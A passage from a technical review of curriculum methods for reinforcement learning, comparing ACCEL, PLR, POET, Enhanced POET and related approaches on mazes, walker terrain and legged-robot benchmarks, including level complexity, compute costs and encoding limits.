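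The drop from 0.79 to 0.58 may overstate the gain from editing. Without edits, ACCEL is almost the same as PLR. It plays about 100 random levels for every 90 replays, while PLR plays 100 for every 100. Yet Parker-Holder and colleagues report 0.69 for PLR, 11 points above ACCEL without edits. They don't state how long that PLR agent had trained, so the two figures may not be comparable. If they are, editing adds between 10 and 21 points. ACCEL and PLR nearly tied in the well-tuned 2023 re-implementation, which is a reason to lean towards the lower end.

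The same experiment replaced random edits with the learned editor, which reached 0.74. Both figures have standard errors of 0.04, so the learned editor may not be worse than random editing, but it wasn't a clear improvement. Random edits seem to be good enough in the maze as long as ACCEL can discard the bad ones.

### A benchmark with easy-level controls

None of these experiments includes an agent trained on easy levels without selection. Gilewicz and colleagues added that control in their October 2026 benchmark of four-legged robots. The five robots were W01-TEK, built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They used PPO to train the same kind of agent under each of fourteen curricula, five times per robot, for a total of 350 runs. Each run lasted 300 million simulation steps for W01-TEK and a billion for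 the others.

A level consists of eight numbers between 0 and 1, plus a random seed. The numbers set the slope, the height and width of stairs, the height and wavelength of bumps, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. The benchmark makes a level θ easier by moving it towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

The difficulty, d, runs from 0 to 1. A staircase with 4 cm steps at d = 1 has 1 cm steps at d = 0.25 and 0.4 cm steps at d = 0.1. An attempt succeeds if the robot never falls and ends far enough from where it started. The policy doesn't observe the terrain, so the robot can't plan a step over an obstacle and has to rely on a gait that copes with whatever it meets.

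Four of the curricula use neither edits nor a level buffer and don't score levels by regret:

- Domain randomisation draws levels at full difficulty.
- The easy control draws random levels at a difficulty of 0.1, from the same generator that supplies ACCEL's new levels.
- The mixed control gives each random level its own difficulty, drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
- The terrain curriculum adapts a method that Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues designed for training legged robots. It has eleven rows of difficulty, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A group of 32 simulated robots shares one terrain and moves up a row when at least half of them succeed. It moves down a row if they cover less than half the distance their commands call for.

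ACCEL starts here with levels at a difficulty of 0.1 and edits two of the eight numbers at a time, changing each by up to 0.1. It scores levels by positive value loss, as in the original.

The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to ACCEL. Steps spent on scoring levels count towards the total, so on Go1 ACCEL's agent learned from only 786 million of its billion steps, while the easy control learned from all of them. ACCEL also tested far fewer edits, roughly one edited level for every five replays, compared with one for every replay in the 2022 experiments. It scored edited copies only in the rounds without training, and only copies from the latest batch of replays.

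### ACCEL against easy levels alone

Gilewicz and colleagues tested the agents on 2,048 random levels at each of three difficulties. They also built a held-out set with seven kinds of terrain: stairs up and down, slopes up and down, trenches, waves and random blocks. The table shows success rates in percent, first for ACCEL and then for the easy control. Bold marks differences that are significant at p < 0.05 in a Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of runs vary equally. The paper doesn't report this test for the pair, but it can be calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

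| Robot | Difficulty 0.25 | Difficulty 0.5 | Full difficulty | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 90.5 / 90.2 | 83.4 / 81.8 | **39.5 / 37.8** | **57.5 / 55.4** |
| Go1 | **53.7 / 61.6** | **39.3 / 46.8** | 16.0 / 13.2 | **45.1 / 38.6** |
| Go2 | 27.8 / 33.2 | 15.7 / 14.5 | **4.4 / 2.3** | **33.4 / 23.8** |
| Barkour | 54.7 / 59.5 | 25.0 / 20.9 | **4.0 / 2.4** | **38.3 / 28.3** |
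| Spot | **17.4 / 14.1** | **5.5 / 2.3** | **0.5 / 0.1** | **17.1 / 8.0** |

On gentle random terrain, the easy control roughly matched or beat ACCEL on every robot except Spot. It led on Go1 even on the hardest quarter of the levels at difficulty 0.25, where it succeeded 60% of the time and ACCEL 50%.

ACCEL's relative performance improves as the terrain gets harder. It had the higher average on two of the five robots at a difficulty of 0.25, on four at 0.5 and on all five at full difficulty. On the held-out terrain it was significantly better on all five, with p-values of about 0.01 or lower. The Go1 result at 0.5 is barely significant, and one false positive would be unsurprising among twenty comparisons with no correction for their number. The held-out results are too consistent to be explained this way.

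The held-out terrain is both unfamiliar and severe. Its stairs, for example, have steps 2 to 8 cm high, while upward steps at a difficulty of 0.25 are at most 1.25 cm high. ACCEL's advantage there may therefore have as much to do with the size of the obstacles as with their layout. That would fit its lead at full difficulty, where the ordinary random generator produces the layouts.

Gilewicz and colleagues also measured how large a single kind of obstacle each robot could pass half the time, with the rest of the ground flat. Lengths are in the benchmark's standard units, which it scales to the size of each robot:

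| Robot and obstacle | Easy control | ACCEL | Terrain curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1, gaps | 2.1 cm | 0.8 cm | 2.1 cm |
| Go1, stairs down | 6.1 cm | 7.8 cm | 7.7 cm |
| Go2, stairs down | 2.7 cm | 5.8 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Barkour, gaps | 1.5 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Barkour, stairs down | 3.3 cm | 5.0 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Barkour, downhill slope | 11.5° | 18.6° | 19.3° |

These figures suggest why the two kinds of test disagree. At a difficulty of 0.25, gaps are at most 1.5 cm wide, so a robot that can cross narrow gaps has a large advantage. On Go1 and Barkour, ranking the methods by the widest gap they can cross gives almost the same order as ranking them by success at this difficulty. The held-out trenches are at least 5 cm wide, and no robot except W01-TEK crossed a gap wider than 2.7 cm. Skill with narrow gaps therefore probably helps little in the held-out tests, while skill with steep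 slopes and downward stairs, where ACCEL did much better than the easy control, probably helps a lot.

### Harder levels without edits

The easy control never sees a level above a difficulty of 0.1. Its weakness on severe terrain could therefore come from a lack of practice on harder levels, which needn't involve editing. The mixed control helps to check this, since it includes harder levels but doesn't choose among them. These are the success rates on the held-out terrain, in percent:

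| Robot | Easy control | Mixed control | Terrain curriculum | ACCEL | ACCEL, learning-progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 55.4 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Go1 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 40.4 |
| Go2 | 23.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| Barkour | 28.3 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 38.3 | 30.1 |
| Spot | 8.0 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 17.1 | 9.0 |

Simply mixing in harder levels recovered all of ACCEL's advantage over the easy control on W01-TEK, and between 38% and 60% of it on the other four robots. ACCEL was still significantly better than the mixed control on Go2, Barkour and Spot, and the difference on Go1 was borderline significant.

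The terrain curriculum is a stronger baseline because it also adjusts to the robot's progress. On held-out terrain, ACCEL was significantly better on Go2 and Spot, significantly worse on Barkour, and about the same on W01-TEK and Go1. A simple rule based on success can therefore do roughly as well as editing and regret, but someone has to arrange the levels from easy to hard, which is simple for slopes and stairs but less obvious for mazes.

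The terrain curriculum was in the top group for 13 of the benchmark's 20 combinations of robot and test set, more than any other method, and ACCEL was second with 11. The top group contains the method with the best average and all those not significantly below it. Counting memberships is a rough way to rank methods, because a method with erratic results can qualify when its margin of error is large. On W01-TEK, for example, one variant of PAIRED that averaged 70% was in the top group at a difficulty of 0.25, while the easy control, which averaged 90%, was not.

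The random tests also favor the terrain curriculum, since its rows come from the same formula as the easier test levels. The curriculum still did well on the held-out terrain, where it doesn't have that advantage. Spot is the exception, as the terrain curriculum wasn't in the top group on any of that robot's four test sets.

The last column of the table shows a version of ACCEL with the same easy start and the same edits, but it scores levels by learning progress instead of positive value loss. Learning progress is the change in the agent's return since its last visit to a level. This version's held-out results are within two points of the easy control's on every robot. The original ACCEL did significantly better on every robot except Go2, where some runs with the learning-progress score never learned to walk.

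Editing an easy level is therefore not enough to prepare an agent for severe terrain. The harder copies also have to score high enough to be kept, and the learning-progress score may work badly here because it gives every new edited level a 0, as there is no earlier visit for comparison. The benchmark doesn't include the opposite variant, which would keep ACCEL's easy start, replay and score but get harder levels from another source. So ACCEL's remaining lead over the mixed control could come from editing, from replay and scoring, or from both together.

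These rankings might change with longer training. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising after a billion steps, and all the open questions about gaps and slopes concern agents that were still learning. On Spot, the methods differed by at most 3.8 points at a difficulty of 0.25.

### Editing only after the agent succeeds

ACCEL edits a level as soon as the agent has practised on it, whether or not the agent can solve it. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests a method, PATH, that waits until the agent can solve a level before editing it. PATH treats levels as points on a graph, with an arrow from each level to the slightly harder ones that a single edit can produce. The agent follows many paths through this graph at once, each starting from an easy level.

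In the maze, a path begins with an empty room. Once the agent's average return there reaches a set threshold, PATH adds one to five blocks, and the agent moves on to the new level. The path ends at 60 blocks. If the agent doesn't reach the threshold within a fixed number of tries, PATH drops the path and starts another. A later phase uses positive value loss to concentrate training on promising parts of the graph, but the maze runs ended before reaching it, so PATH's maze agents trained on edited levels without any selection by regret.

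After 20,000 updates, these agents solved about 98% of attempts on ten hand-built mazes, while ACCEL and PLR both solved around 80%. ACCEL was nearly perfect in the middle half of its results, so a minority of poor results must have lowered its average. On 1,000 random mazes, PATH solved 99.4%, PLR 97.7%, ACCEL 97.6% and domain randomisation 95.0%. The choice of curriculum therefore mattered far more on the hand-built mazes than on the random ones.

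PATH did better on the walker too. Liu and Chen let all eight terrain parameters vary and again trained for 20,000 updates. On the five types of course used in the ACCEL paper, PATH's average return was about 260 and ACCEL's was below 140. On 1,000 random terrains, PATH solved 11%, ACCEL 4%, PLR 2% and domain randomisation 1%.

ACCEL and PATH both start with easy levels and make similar edits, so much of the difference between them probably comes from when the agent moves on to a harder level and which levels it practises. If so, editing can do more than ACCEL's results suggest. However, PATH's advantage depends on someone specifying which edits make a level harder and what return counts as success. ACCEL does not need such a threshold because it uses regret.

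Regret became useful later in the walker runs. PATH switched to its second phase after about 8,000 updates. On the gap course, a version that kept choosing paths at random improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while a version that used positive value loss from the start improved more slowly but eventually overtook it. PATH, which combines the two, solved more random terrain than either. This suggests that broad practice on gradually harder levels is enough early on, and that choosing levels by their scores helps once most of the easier ones are familiar.

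If an agent will face only gentle terrain, there is little reason to use ACCEL instead of easy random levels, which need no buffer or scoring. Editing is more useful for winding mazes and for obstacles well beyond the easy range, provided the method also keeps the right levels. It is still unclear whether small edits are better than other ways of raising the difficulty. A direct test would keep ACCEL's replay and scoring but replace every edited level with a new random one of similar difficulty, from a generator that starts easy and widens its range as the agent improves.

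## How complex the levels become and what that costs

POET and ACCEL can both turn nearly flat ground into terrain that passes all three of POET's thresholds, for stump height, gap width and roughness. The ACCEL paper argues that its method reaches comparable complexity with a tiny fraction of POET's computation. ACCEL certainly uses much less, but the two papers grade different kinds of levels, and the size of the reduction depends on which steps are counted.

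### The levels that POET solved

Wang and colleagues graded the levels that POET had both made and solved in its three main runs. Each run solved levels of every grade, including extremely challenging ones. The paper shows the share of each grade in a chart without stating the percentages, but it does report how long the levels took to solve, counting from the iteration when POET created them:

| Grade | Average iterations | 95% confidence interval | Walker steps, at most |
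|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 638 | ± 133 | 0.65 billion |
| Very challenging | 1,180 | ± 343 | 1.2 billion |
| Extremely challenging | 2,178 | ± 368 | 2.2 billion |

The last column is the number of iterations multiplied by the 512 episodes in each training step and by the limit of 2,000 time steps per episode. By this estimate, POET could use as much simulation on one extremely challenging level as ACCEL used in an entire walker run of 30,000 updates.

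These averages leave out some of the training. A new level starts with an agent that has already trained on the level's ancestors, and an extremely challenging level has at least 14 generations of them. The averages also cover only levels that POET solved, so they exclude any time spent on hard levels it retired unsolved.

The solving times suggest that the grades reflect difficulty. Levels that passed all three thresholds took more than three times as long to solve as levels that passed one, even though agents usually started the three-threshold levels with more experience.

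### The levels in ACCEL's buffer

To compare ACCEL with POET, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten agents for 50,000 updates each. They turned stairs off, leaving the five parameters used in POET's main runs, and graded the levels in ACCEL's buffer during training. The share of extremely challenging levels kept rising. The paper again shows this result in a chart and gives no percentages in the text. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis that includes the ACCEL work, describes the same experiment, so it isn't separate confirmation.

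ACCEL's starting levels have stumps up to 0.4 high, gaps up to 0.8 wide and a roughness of at most 0.6. Even a level that starts at the top of these ranges needs 10 upward edits to reach the stump threshold, 13 to reach the gap threshold and about 13 to reach the roughness threshold. At three edits per generation, these roughly 36 edits take at least about 12 generations, close to POET's minimum of 14. Levels will usually take more generations than this, because ACCEL's edits are as likely to lower a parameter as to raise it.

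### Why the comparison is loose

POET's chart shows levels that an agent solved, while ACCEL's shows levels in the buffer, which the agent may never have solved. A level stays in the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough, which on the walker can happen without the agent reaching the end of the course. Suppose an agent usually falls at the second stump, so its value function predicts a low return. If it gets past the fourth stump on one attempt, its return is higher than predicted and the level gets a positive score, although the agent is still far from the 230 points that POET requires.

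The difference matters because extremely challenging levels are easy to generate if no agent has to solve them. With the usual limits on the terrain parameters, a uniform draw passes the stump threshold 52% of the time, the gap threshold 40% and the roughness threshold 55%. A generator that drew the three values independently would produce an extremely challenging level about 11% of the time, without any training. ACCEL's result is more interesting than random generation because its levels start out nearly flat and enter the buffer only if they score high enough. But the share of extremely challenging levels in the buffer doesn't measure how many of them the agent has mastered.

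In a separate experiment with all eight parameters, Parker-Holder and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring levels after 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 updates and plotted the parameters of those the agent had solved. They concluded that ACCEL had solved many levels about as difficult as those of methods such as POET. This is closer to POET's standard, but they compared plots of individual levels and did not count the solved levels in each grade.

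The ACCEL paper also calls its extremely challenging levels a significant achievement because POET can't create any without its stepping-stone procedure. This refers to the runs in which Wang and colleagues turned transfer off. Those runs produced no extremely challenging levels that POET had both created and solved. Levels in ACCEL's buffer don't have to be solved, so the paper holds POET to a stricter standard.

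#### One seed per level

POET stores a random seed with each level, so its agent always trains on the same course. The difficulty scale, however, uses only the top of each obstacle's range. If a course has five gaps, each drawn at random from a range of 0.4 to 6.4, the range passes the gap threshold, but there is about an 8% chance that no gap is wider than 4.0. An agent could solve that course without crossing a gap of the width used to grade it.

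POET may make such mild courses more common. Its minimal criterion rejects levels that are too hard, so among children with similar parameters, those with a mild seed are more likely to pass. ACCEL could have a similar bias, since it builds on PLR, which also stores seeds to replay the same course. A solved level is therefore weaker evidence of skill than its parameters suggest. ACCEL's agents had little success when Parker-Holder and colleagues tested them on fresh courses drawn from some of POET's hardest settings.

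#### Novelty and drift

POET ranks levels by novelty, which pushes it towards extreme parameters. ACCEL has no novelty bonus, so Parker-Holder and colleagues describe the complexity of its levels as completely emergent, arising only from the pursuit of high regret.

Random drift may also explain part of the rise. A gap can't be narrower than zero, so on nearly flat terrain many edits that would simplify the level have little or no effect, while edits that make it more complex add up. Even if ACCEL kept edited levels at random, some would become more complex over time. Drift alone would probably be slow to push stumps, gaps and roughness all past their thresholds, but the published experiments don't measure how slow. They replace or remove the editor, and none keeps it while removing selection by score.

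POET's novelty bonus is based on the distance between level parameters. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* argues that this distance is a poor guide to how new a level is for the agent, because one set of parameters can produce many different levels, each requiring different behavior. The same objection applies to the difficulty scale, which is also based only on parameters.

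The method proposed there, CENIE (Coverage-based Evaluation of Novelty In Environment), measures novelty from the agent's experience. It keeps a window of recent pairs of situations and actions, and fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to them. It then runs the agent on a candidate level and calculates

Novelty = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the pairs from the new level and p is their probability density under the fitted mixture. If the average log density is −2 on one level and −5 on another, their novelty scores are 2 and 5, and the second level has given the agent less familiar experiences. CENIE combines this score with estimated regret, since an unfamiliar level isn't necessarily a useful one.

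#### POET was not part of the experiment

The comparison is also limited because Parker-Holder and colleagues didn't run POET. They left population-based methods to future work because of the computing they require, and compared their results with those Wang and colleagues had published three years earlier. The two methods also trained different neural networks and used different learning algorithms (evolution strategies for POET, PPO for ACCEL). Even if both papers had counted solved levels, a difference in complexity could have come from the learning algorithm rather than the way each method makes levels.

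### The cost in simulation steps

Wang and colleagues ran POET for up to 25,200 iterations with 20 active levels. Each training step used 512 episodes of up to 2,000 time steps, so the most that ordinary training could have used is

25,200 × 20 × 512 × 2,000 ≈ 516 billion steps

ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps for 30,000 updates on the walker, or about 0.4% of that.

The ACCEL paper's introduction says that ACCEL used less than 0.05% of POET's steps, but its experiments section says less than 0.5%. The smaller figure would be right only if POET had used more than 4.1 trillion steps, eight times the maximum above. The larger figure is consistent with that maximum, so the smaller one may have a misplaced decimal point.

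Transfers add to POET's total, but not enough to justify the smaller figure. The first main run made 18,894 replacement attempts, each with a training step for up to 19 candidates. That adds at most 368 billion steps, for a total of about 884 billion. This total excludes the search for an agent to pair with each new level, unless the published number of attempts already includes it.

The choice of ACCEL run also matters. The figure of 2.07 billion steps comes from the run with eight parameters and 30,000 updates, whereas the comparison of difficulty grades used five parameters and 50,000 updates. At the same number of steps per update, the longer run would have used about 3.45 billion. The agent trains on less than half of ACCEL's steps, and the rest are used only to score levels. In the shorter run, each update used 16 parallel simulations of 2,000 steps, so the agent learned from 0.96 billion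 steps.

| ACCEL's steps | Share of POET's maximum, without transfers | Share of POET's maximum, with transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 updates, all steps | 0.40% | 0.23% |
| 30,000 updates, training steps only | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 50,000 updates, all steps (estimated) | 0.67% | 0.39% |

None of these is below 0.05%. For the 50,000-update run, even the claim of less than 0.5% holds only if POET's total includes transfers.

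POET's true total was lower than these maximums, because an episode ends when the walker falls or finishes the course. As a rough check, simulating 884 billion steps in ten days would have required each of POET's 256 processor cores to average about 4,000 steps per second. If each core actually averaged 1,000, the total was about 221 billion steps. ACCEL's shorter run would then have used 0.9% as many steps as POET, or about a hundred times fewer instead of several hundred times fewer.

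### What the saving pays for

Regret and training one agent instead of 20 explain only part of ACCEL's saving. Not counting transfers, POET used up to about 250 times as many steps as ACCEL used in 30,000 updates. Each of POET's 20 places alone used up to 25.8 billion steps, more than 12 times ACCEL's total. Much of this 12-fold difference probably comes from the length of POET's runs and from evolution strategies, which needs 512 whole episodes for one change to the network. Wang and colleagues point out that POET could use PPO or another learning algorithm instead. Comparing ACCEL with a PPO version of POET would be a fairer test of how much training a single agent saves.

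ACCEL saves less computation than simulation, because each of its training steps takes more computation than a POET step. POET uses evolution strategies, which only has to run the network and record the score. ACCEL uses PPO, which must also calculate how each weight affects the result, and ACCEL's version makes five passes over every batch of training data.

Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours. Each ACCEL run used one V100, a graphics card for data centres, along with ordinary processors. The ACCEL paper's description of its hardware doesn't include a running time, so the computation the two methods used can't be compared exactly. Still, a research group with one suitable machine could repeat an ACCEL run but would need a cluster to repeat a POET run in a reasonable time.

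The two bills also pay for different things, since POET produces a whole collection of solved courses and specialists, while ACCEL produces one agent.

### Whether complex levels are difficult

These papers measure complexity from the level alone, but difficulty also depends on the agent. In the benchmark of four-legged robots by Gilewicz and colleagues, agents trained by domain randomisation solved 84.5% of the random levels at a difficulty of 0.25 when controlling W01-TEK, but only between 14.9% and 34.9% when controlling the other four robots. The levels were defined by the same eight numbers, scaled to each robot's size, and W01-TEK had less training than the others. It scored higher partly because the benchmark's designers had chosen the terrain ranges to suit it.

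This problem is smaller when comparing POET and ACCEL because both use the same two-legged walker, but agents with the same body can still have different skills. A course with high stumps gets the same grade for both agents, even though it may be easy for one that has learned to jump and impossible for one that crouches.

#### Blocks and path length in mazes

Parker-Holder and colleagues measured the complexity of mazes during training by the number of blocks and the length of the shortest path to the goal. ACCEL began with empty rooms, but its training levels came to have significantly more blocks and longer paths than PLR's, on average over five runs.

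The increase in path length is more informative than the increase in block count, because random edits to an empty room will add some blocks even without selection. A block lengthens the shortest path only if it closes off a route that the path was using. A steady rise in path length therefore suggests that ACCEL was keeping edits that made useful structures.

Neither the number of blocks nor the length of the shortest path is a reliable measure of difficulty. A maze with sixty blocks packed into one corner is easy. A long corridor with no side branches has a long shortest path, but the agent only has to keep walking. A shorter maze with several dead ends can be harder because the agent may have to turn back. Counting the wrong turns along the way would measure difficulty better, but the ACCEL paper doesn't report that count.

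#### Testing older agents on newer levels

Testing whether agents fail on the levels is a more direct check of difficulty. Parker-Holder and colleagues first tested saved copies of one maze agent on four generations of a maze. They then extended the test to every generation in that line, grouping the mazes into bands such as generations 30 to 45. The later bands were harder for the early copies of the agent, and the copy from 5,000 updates had its lowest returns there. The copy from 20,000 updates had its highest positive value loss on the later generations, so by ACCEL's own score those mazes offered more to learn for an experienced agent.

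Another test covered more lines of descent, plotting the agent's success rate against block count and path length for 20 mazes from the buffer at 20,000 updates and all their earlier generations. After 5,000 updates, the agent reliably solved only mazes with few blocks and short paths, but after 20,000 it solved almost all the mazes. So for these mazes, both measures track difficulty for an agent early in training.

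The test can't separate the effects of block count and path length, because edits tend to increase both together. Finding out which matters more would require mazes with equal block counts and different path lengths, or the reverse. The 20 lines are also a selected group, since mazes that became more complex without becoming useful would have dropped out earlier. Including those mazes could weaken the relationship.

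The final agent solved nearly all these mazes, which shows that it had learned to handle the complexity ACCEL produced, but also that it had little left to learn from the sampled mazes about reaching the goal. Similarly, Rutherford and colleagues later found that in their robot-navigation simulator, ACCEL's buffer consisted mostly of levels the agent had already mastered.

The small lava grid gives another reason not to equate the number of obstacles with difficulty. ACCEL's training levels there contained more lava than those of the other methods, yet its agents' returns on them were nearly perfect. On random levels with ten lava tiles, the same agents' average return was only 0.49. The comparison is imperfect because some random layouts may be impossible and agents can become familiar with levels they replay. Random levels could have up to 20 lava tiles, so ACCEL's probably had around ten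 or more. If so, the position of the lava mattered at least as much as the amount.

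## Whether the way levels are encoded sets the limit

POET's original encoding can describe only stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A long run may stop producing useful new levels because the encoding can't describe any more of them, because the search has settled on a few kinds of level and left many others untried, or because the agents have stopped improving. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang and colleagues blamed the encoding and replaced it, and their experiment is still the main test of that explanation.

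An encoding can run out of levels that require something new from an agent long before a search has tried every level it allows. With POET's step sizes, the stump and gap ranges can take 351 settings each, which gives about 123,000 combinations before counting roughness and the random seed. A run of 60,000 iterations makes new levels only 400 times, so it can try only a small part of them. But agents that can cross gaps of 6.0 and stumps of 2.4 will probably cope with most of the milder combinations, and combinations near the maximum values may be impossible for any walker.

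### Terrain drawn by a network

Enhanced POET generates terrain with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that turns coordinates into a pattern. Here the network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, and repeating this from left to right produces the whole course. A separate network still controls the walker.

The first CPPNs connect the input directly to the output, so they usually draw flat or sloping ground. An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) then mutates them by changing their weights and occasionally adding or removing units, each of which applies a simple function such as a sine or a square. Suppose a CPPN draws the slope y = 0.1x. Adding a sine unit could change it to y = 0.1x + 0.5 sin(2x), a slope with evenly spaced hills. If a later mutation squares x before the sine, the hills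 get closer together towards the end of the course, although nobody defined a parameter for hills of this kind.

CPPNs can keep growing, so the encoding puts no fixed limit on how intricate the ground becomes. But these networks return only one height for each position, so they can't produce an overhang or a tunnel. Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their range in writing that CPPNs can in theory express any possible landscape.

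### Novelty as a change in ranking

The original POET measured novelty by the distance between two levels' parameters, which doesn't work for CPPNs. Two of these networks may have different numbers of weights, and very different networks may generate almost the same terrain. Enhanced POET therefore compares levels by how the agents perform on them.

POET runs all the current agents, and those of retired levels, on the new level. It clips very low and very high scores, because differences between two clear failures or two easy successes give little information about the level. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best. The distance between two levels is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks, and POET averages it over the five nearest levels as before.

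In an example with five agents, one (E) walks with a leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| Agent | Score on flat ground | Rank value | Score on stumps | Rank value | Difference in rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 | 0.5 | 120 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 270 | 0.25 | 60 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 240 | 0 | 180 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | 200 | −0.25 | 90 | −0.25 | 0 |
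| E | 150 | −0.5 | 230 | 0.5 | −1 |

The squared differences add up to 1.875, so the distance is about 1.37. The maximum for five agents is 1.58, when the two levels rank them in exactly opposite order. If every agent scores 30 points lower on a third course than on flat ground but their order stays the same, the distance between those two courses is 0, however different they look.

Levels therefore score higher on this measure if they call for different abilities, and making a level equally harder for every agent doesn't raise its score. The measure also requires a population of different agents, so using it in ACCEL would mean training more than one.

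Wang and colleagues first tried the new measure with the old encoding. POET produced and solved levels as varied and difficult as before, but it needed 82% more training steps. Some slowdown was likely, because the old measure was designed specifically for these obstacles. The new measure, however, also works with encodings for which nobody has a good measure of distance.

In a separate test on the old encoding, the stricter transfer rule gave a replacement rate of 22%, close to the 17.9% in the Innovation Engine, the picture-evolving program that helped inspire POET. The rule saves computation because POET runs the extra training step only for candidates that have passed the test without it.

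### Counting new levels that agents later solve

The difficulty thresholds for stumps, gaps and roughness don't apply to terrain drawn by a CPPN, so comparing the two versions of POET required another measure. Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A level counts if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too hard nor too easy when tested against all the agents the run has produced so far, including retired ones.
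- An agent in the run eventually solves it.

For example, if a run makes 200 levels, of which 50 are trivial for some earlier agent and another 30 are never solved, the count is 120.

In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it rose almost linearly until the runs ended at 60,000, slowing slightly after 30,000. These are medians over five runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder levels, on which agents need more training before they score well enough for the level to have offspring.

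The comparison changes the encoding, the novelty measure and the transfer rule at once. Wang and colleagues tested the new novelty measure and the new transfer rule separately on the old encoding, and neither made the levels more difficult, which suggests that the encoding accounts for most of the difference. But those tests used the difficulty thresholds instead of ANNECS, and they didn't combine the two changes. Running the enhanced algorithm on the old encoding for 60,000 iterations would be a much better test. If the ANNECS count still levelled off at about 20,000 iterations, the encoding would be the likely cause.

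A rising count also doesn't prove that levels are getting harder. POET's agents are specialists, so a course may be moderately difficult for all of them only because its shape is unfamiliar. CPPNs can generate unfamiliar shapes indefinitely, so the count could keep growing even if difficulty stayed constant.

Direct training and a smooth curriculum both did far worse on levels from late in a run than on early ones, which is better evidence that difficulty rose. Each attempt received as much simulation as POET had used on the target level and its ancestors, including transfers. Late levels usually have more ancestors, so attempts on them usually received more simulation, which makes their failures more convincing.

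Each run of the experiment trained 40 agents at a time and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. That is 216,000 core-hours, 3.5 times as many as a run of the original POET. Ordinary training could use up to 2.5 trillion simulation steps, more than a thousand times as many as ACCEL used in its main walker runs.

Wang and colleagues expect even this version to eventually run out of new obstacle courses, once it has found all those the walker can physically cross. They attribute this limit to the domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". Runs that end while the count is still rising can't test this claim.

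### Whether the agents' networks are too small

In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) suspected that Enhanced POET's levels become too complex for its agents, whose networks all have two hidden layers of 40 units however hard the terrain gets. They kept the CPPN terrain but used NEAT to evolve the agents too, so that their networks could grow. To save computation, they halved the number of active levels to 20.

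Growth in ANNECS slowed after about 13,000 iterations with fixed networks but stayed steady in the best version with evolving networks. A fixed network with two layers of only 20 units did much worse than the standard one, so network size seems to matter.

However, the best version usually ended up with fewer units than the fixed networks it beat, which makes it unlikely that 40 units per layer were too few. The two versions also used different training algorithms, and the one with evolving networks ran many more test episodes, so more thorough exploration could explain its lead. Each method had only two runs because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours.

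The results still suggest that the encoding isn't the only limit. Enhanced POET's growth barely slowed before 30,000 iterations with 40 active levels, but this version's growth slowed at 13,000 with 20 active levels and the same kind of terrain. The smaller population may have left agents with fewer useful starting points. Nasir and colleagues also found that evolving agents did poorly without transfer or with random transfers, which supports POET's earlier result on a new encoding.

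### How ACCEL's buffer can narrow

For the walker, ACCEL uses POET's old encoding with the same maximum values, such as stumps 5.0 high and gaps 10.0 wide. These limits probably didn't restrict the published runs, because ACCEL's agents couldn't fully solve the Hardcore course, where gaps are at most 3.0 wide, and the encoding allows much harder terrain than that.

Mazes have less room to get harder. A corridor folded back and forth through the 13 × 13 interior is 97 cells long, so routes can't keep getting longer on this grid. ACCEL's final agent already solved almost all of the mazes sampled from its buffer. A larger grid would allow longer routes without any change to the algorithm.

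ACCEL's search can also narrow before it has tried all the levels the encoding can represent. ACCEL edits the levels it replays, and replay strongly favours those with the highest scores. With the settings for the maze and the lava grid, the top-scoring level receives about 61% of all draws. If small edits preserve regret, as ACCEL assumes, many edited copies of that level will also score well and enter the buffer, since ACCEL has no rule against storing near-copies.

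*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* measured this effect on lava grids, comparing a small buffer that received no new random levels with a larger one that kept adding them. Descendants of ten starting levels made up far more of the highest-scoring levels in the small buffer. The paper gives the shares only in a chart, and describes the highest-scoring group as the top 200 levels in one place and the top 100 in another.

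Parker-Holder and colleagues doubt that adjusting such settings will be enough in more open-ended environments. They suggest rewarding variety directly, but leave open whether that would require a population of agents. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' family tree of the first 100 levels in an Enhanced POET run has several deep branches. The tree includes retired levels, so it isn't directly comparable with a buffer, but POET does have a rule that favours unusual levels.

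Later methods add such a rule without a population. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) compares levels by a sample of situations that represent each one. Comparing the walker's parameters directly would require deciding how much roughness equals a given change in gap width. CENIE, from *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, measures novelty using the agent's experience. In its version of ACCEL, each level gets one replay probability based on novelty and another based on regret, and a setting controls their weights. With equal weights, a level with a novelty probability of 10% and a regret probability of 2% has a 6% chance of replay.

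Changing how levels are chosen for replay can stop one family of levels from dominating training. It also affects which levels ACCEL edits, since ACCEL edits levels after replaying them. But it can't produce anything the encoding doesn't allow, such as a moving obstacle in a maze made only of walls.

### Levels written as programs

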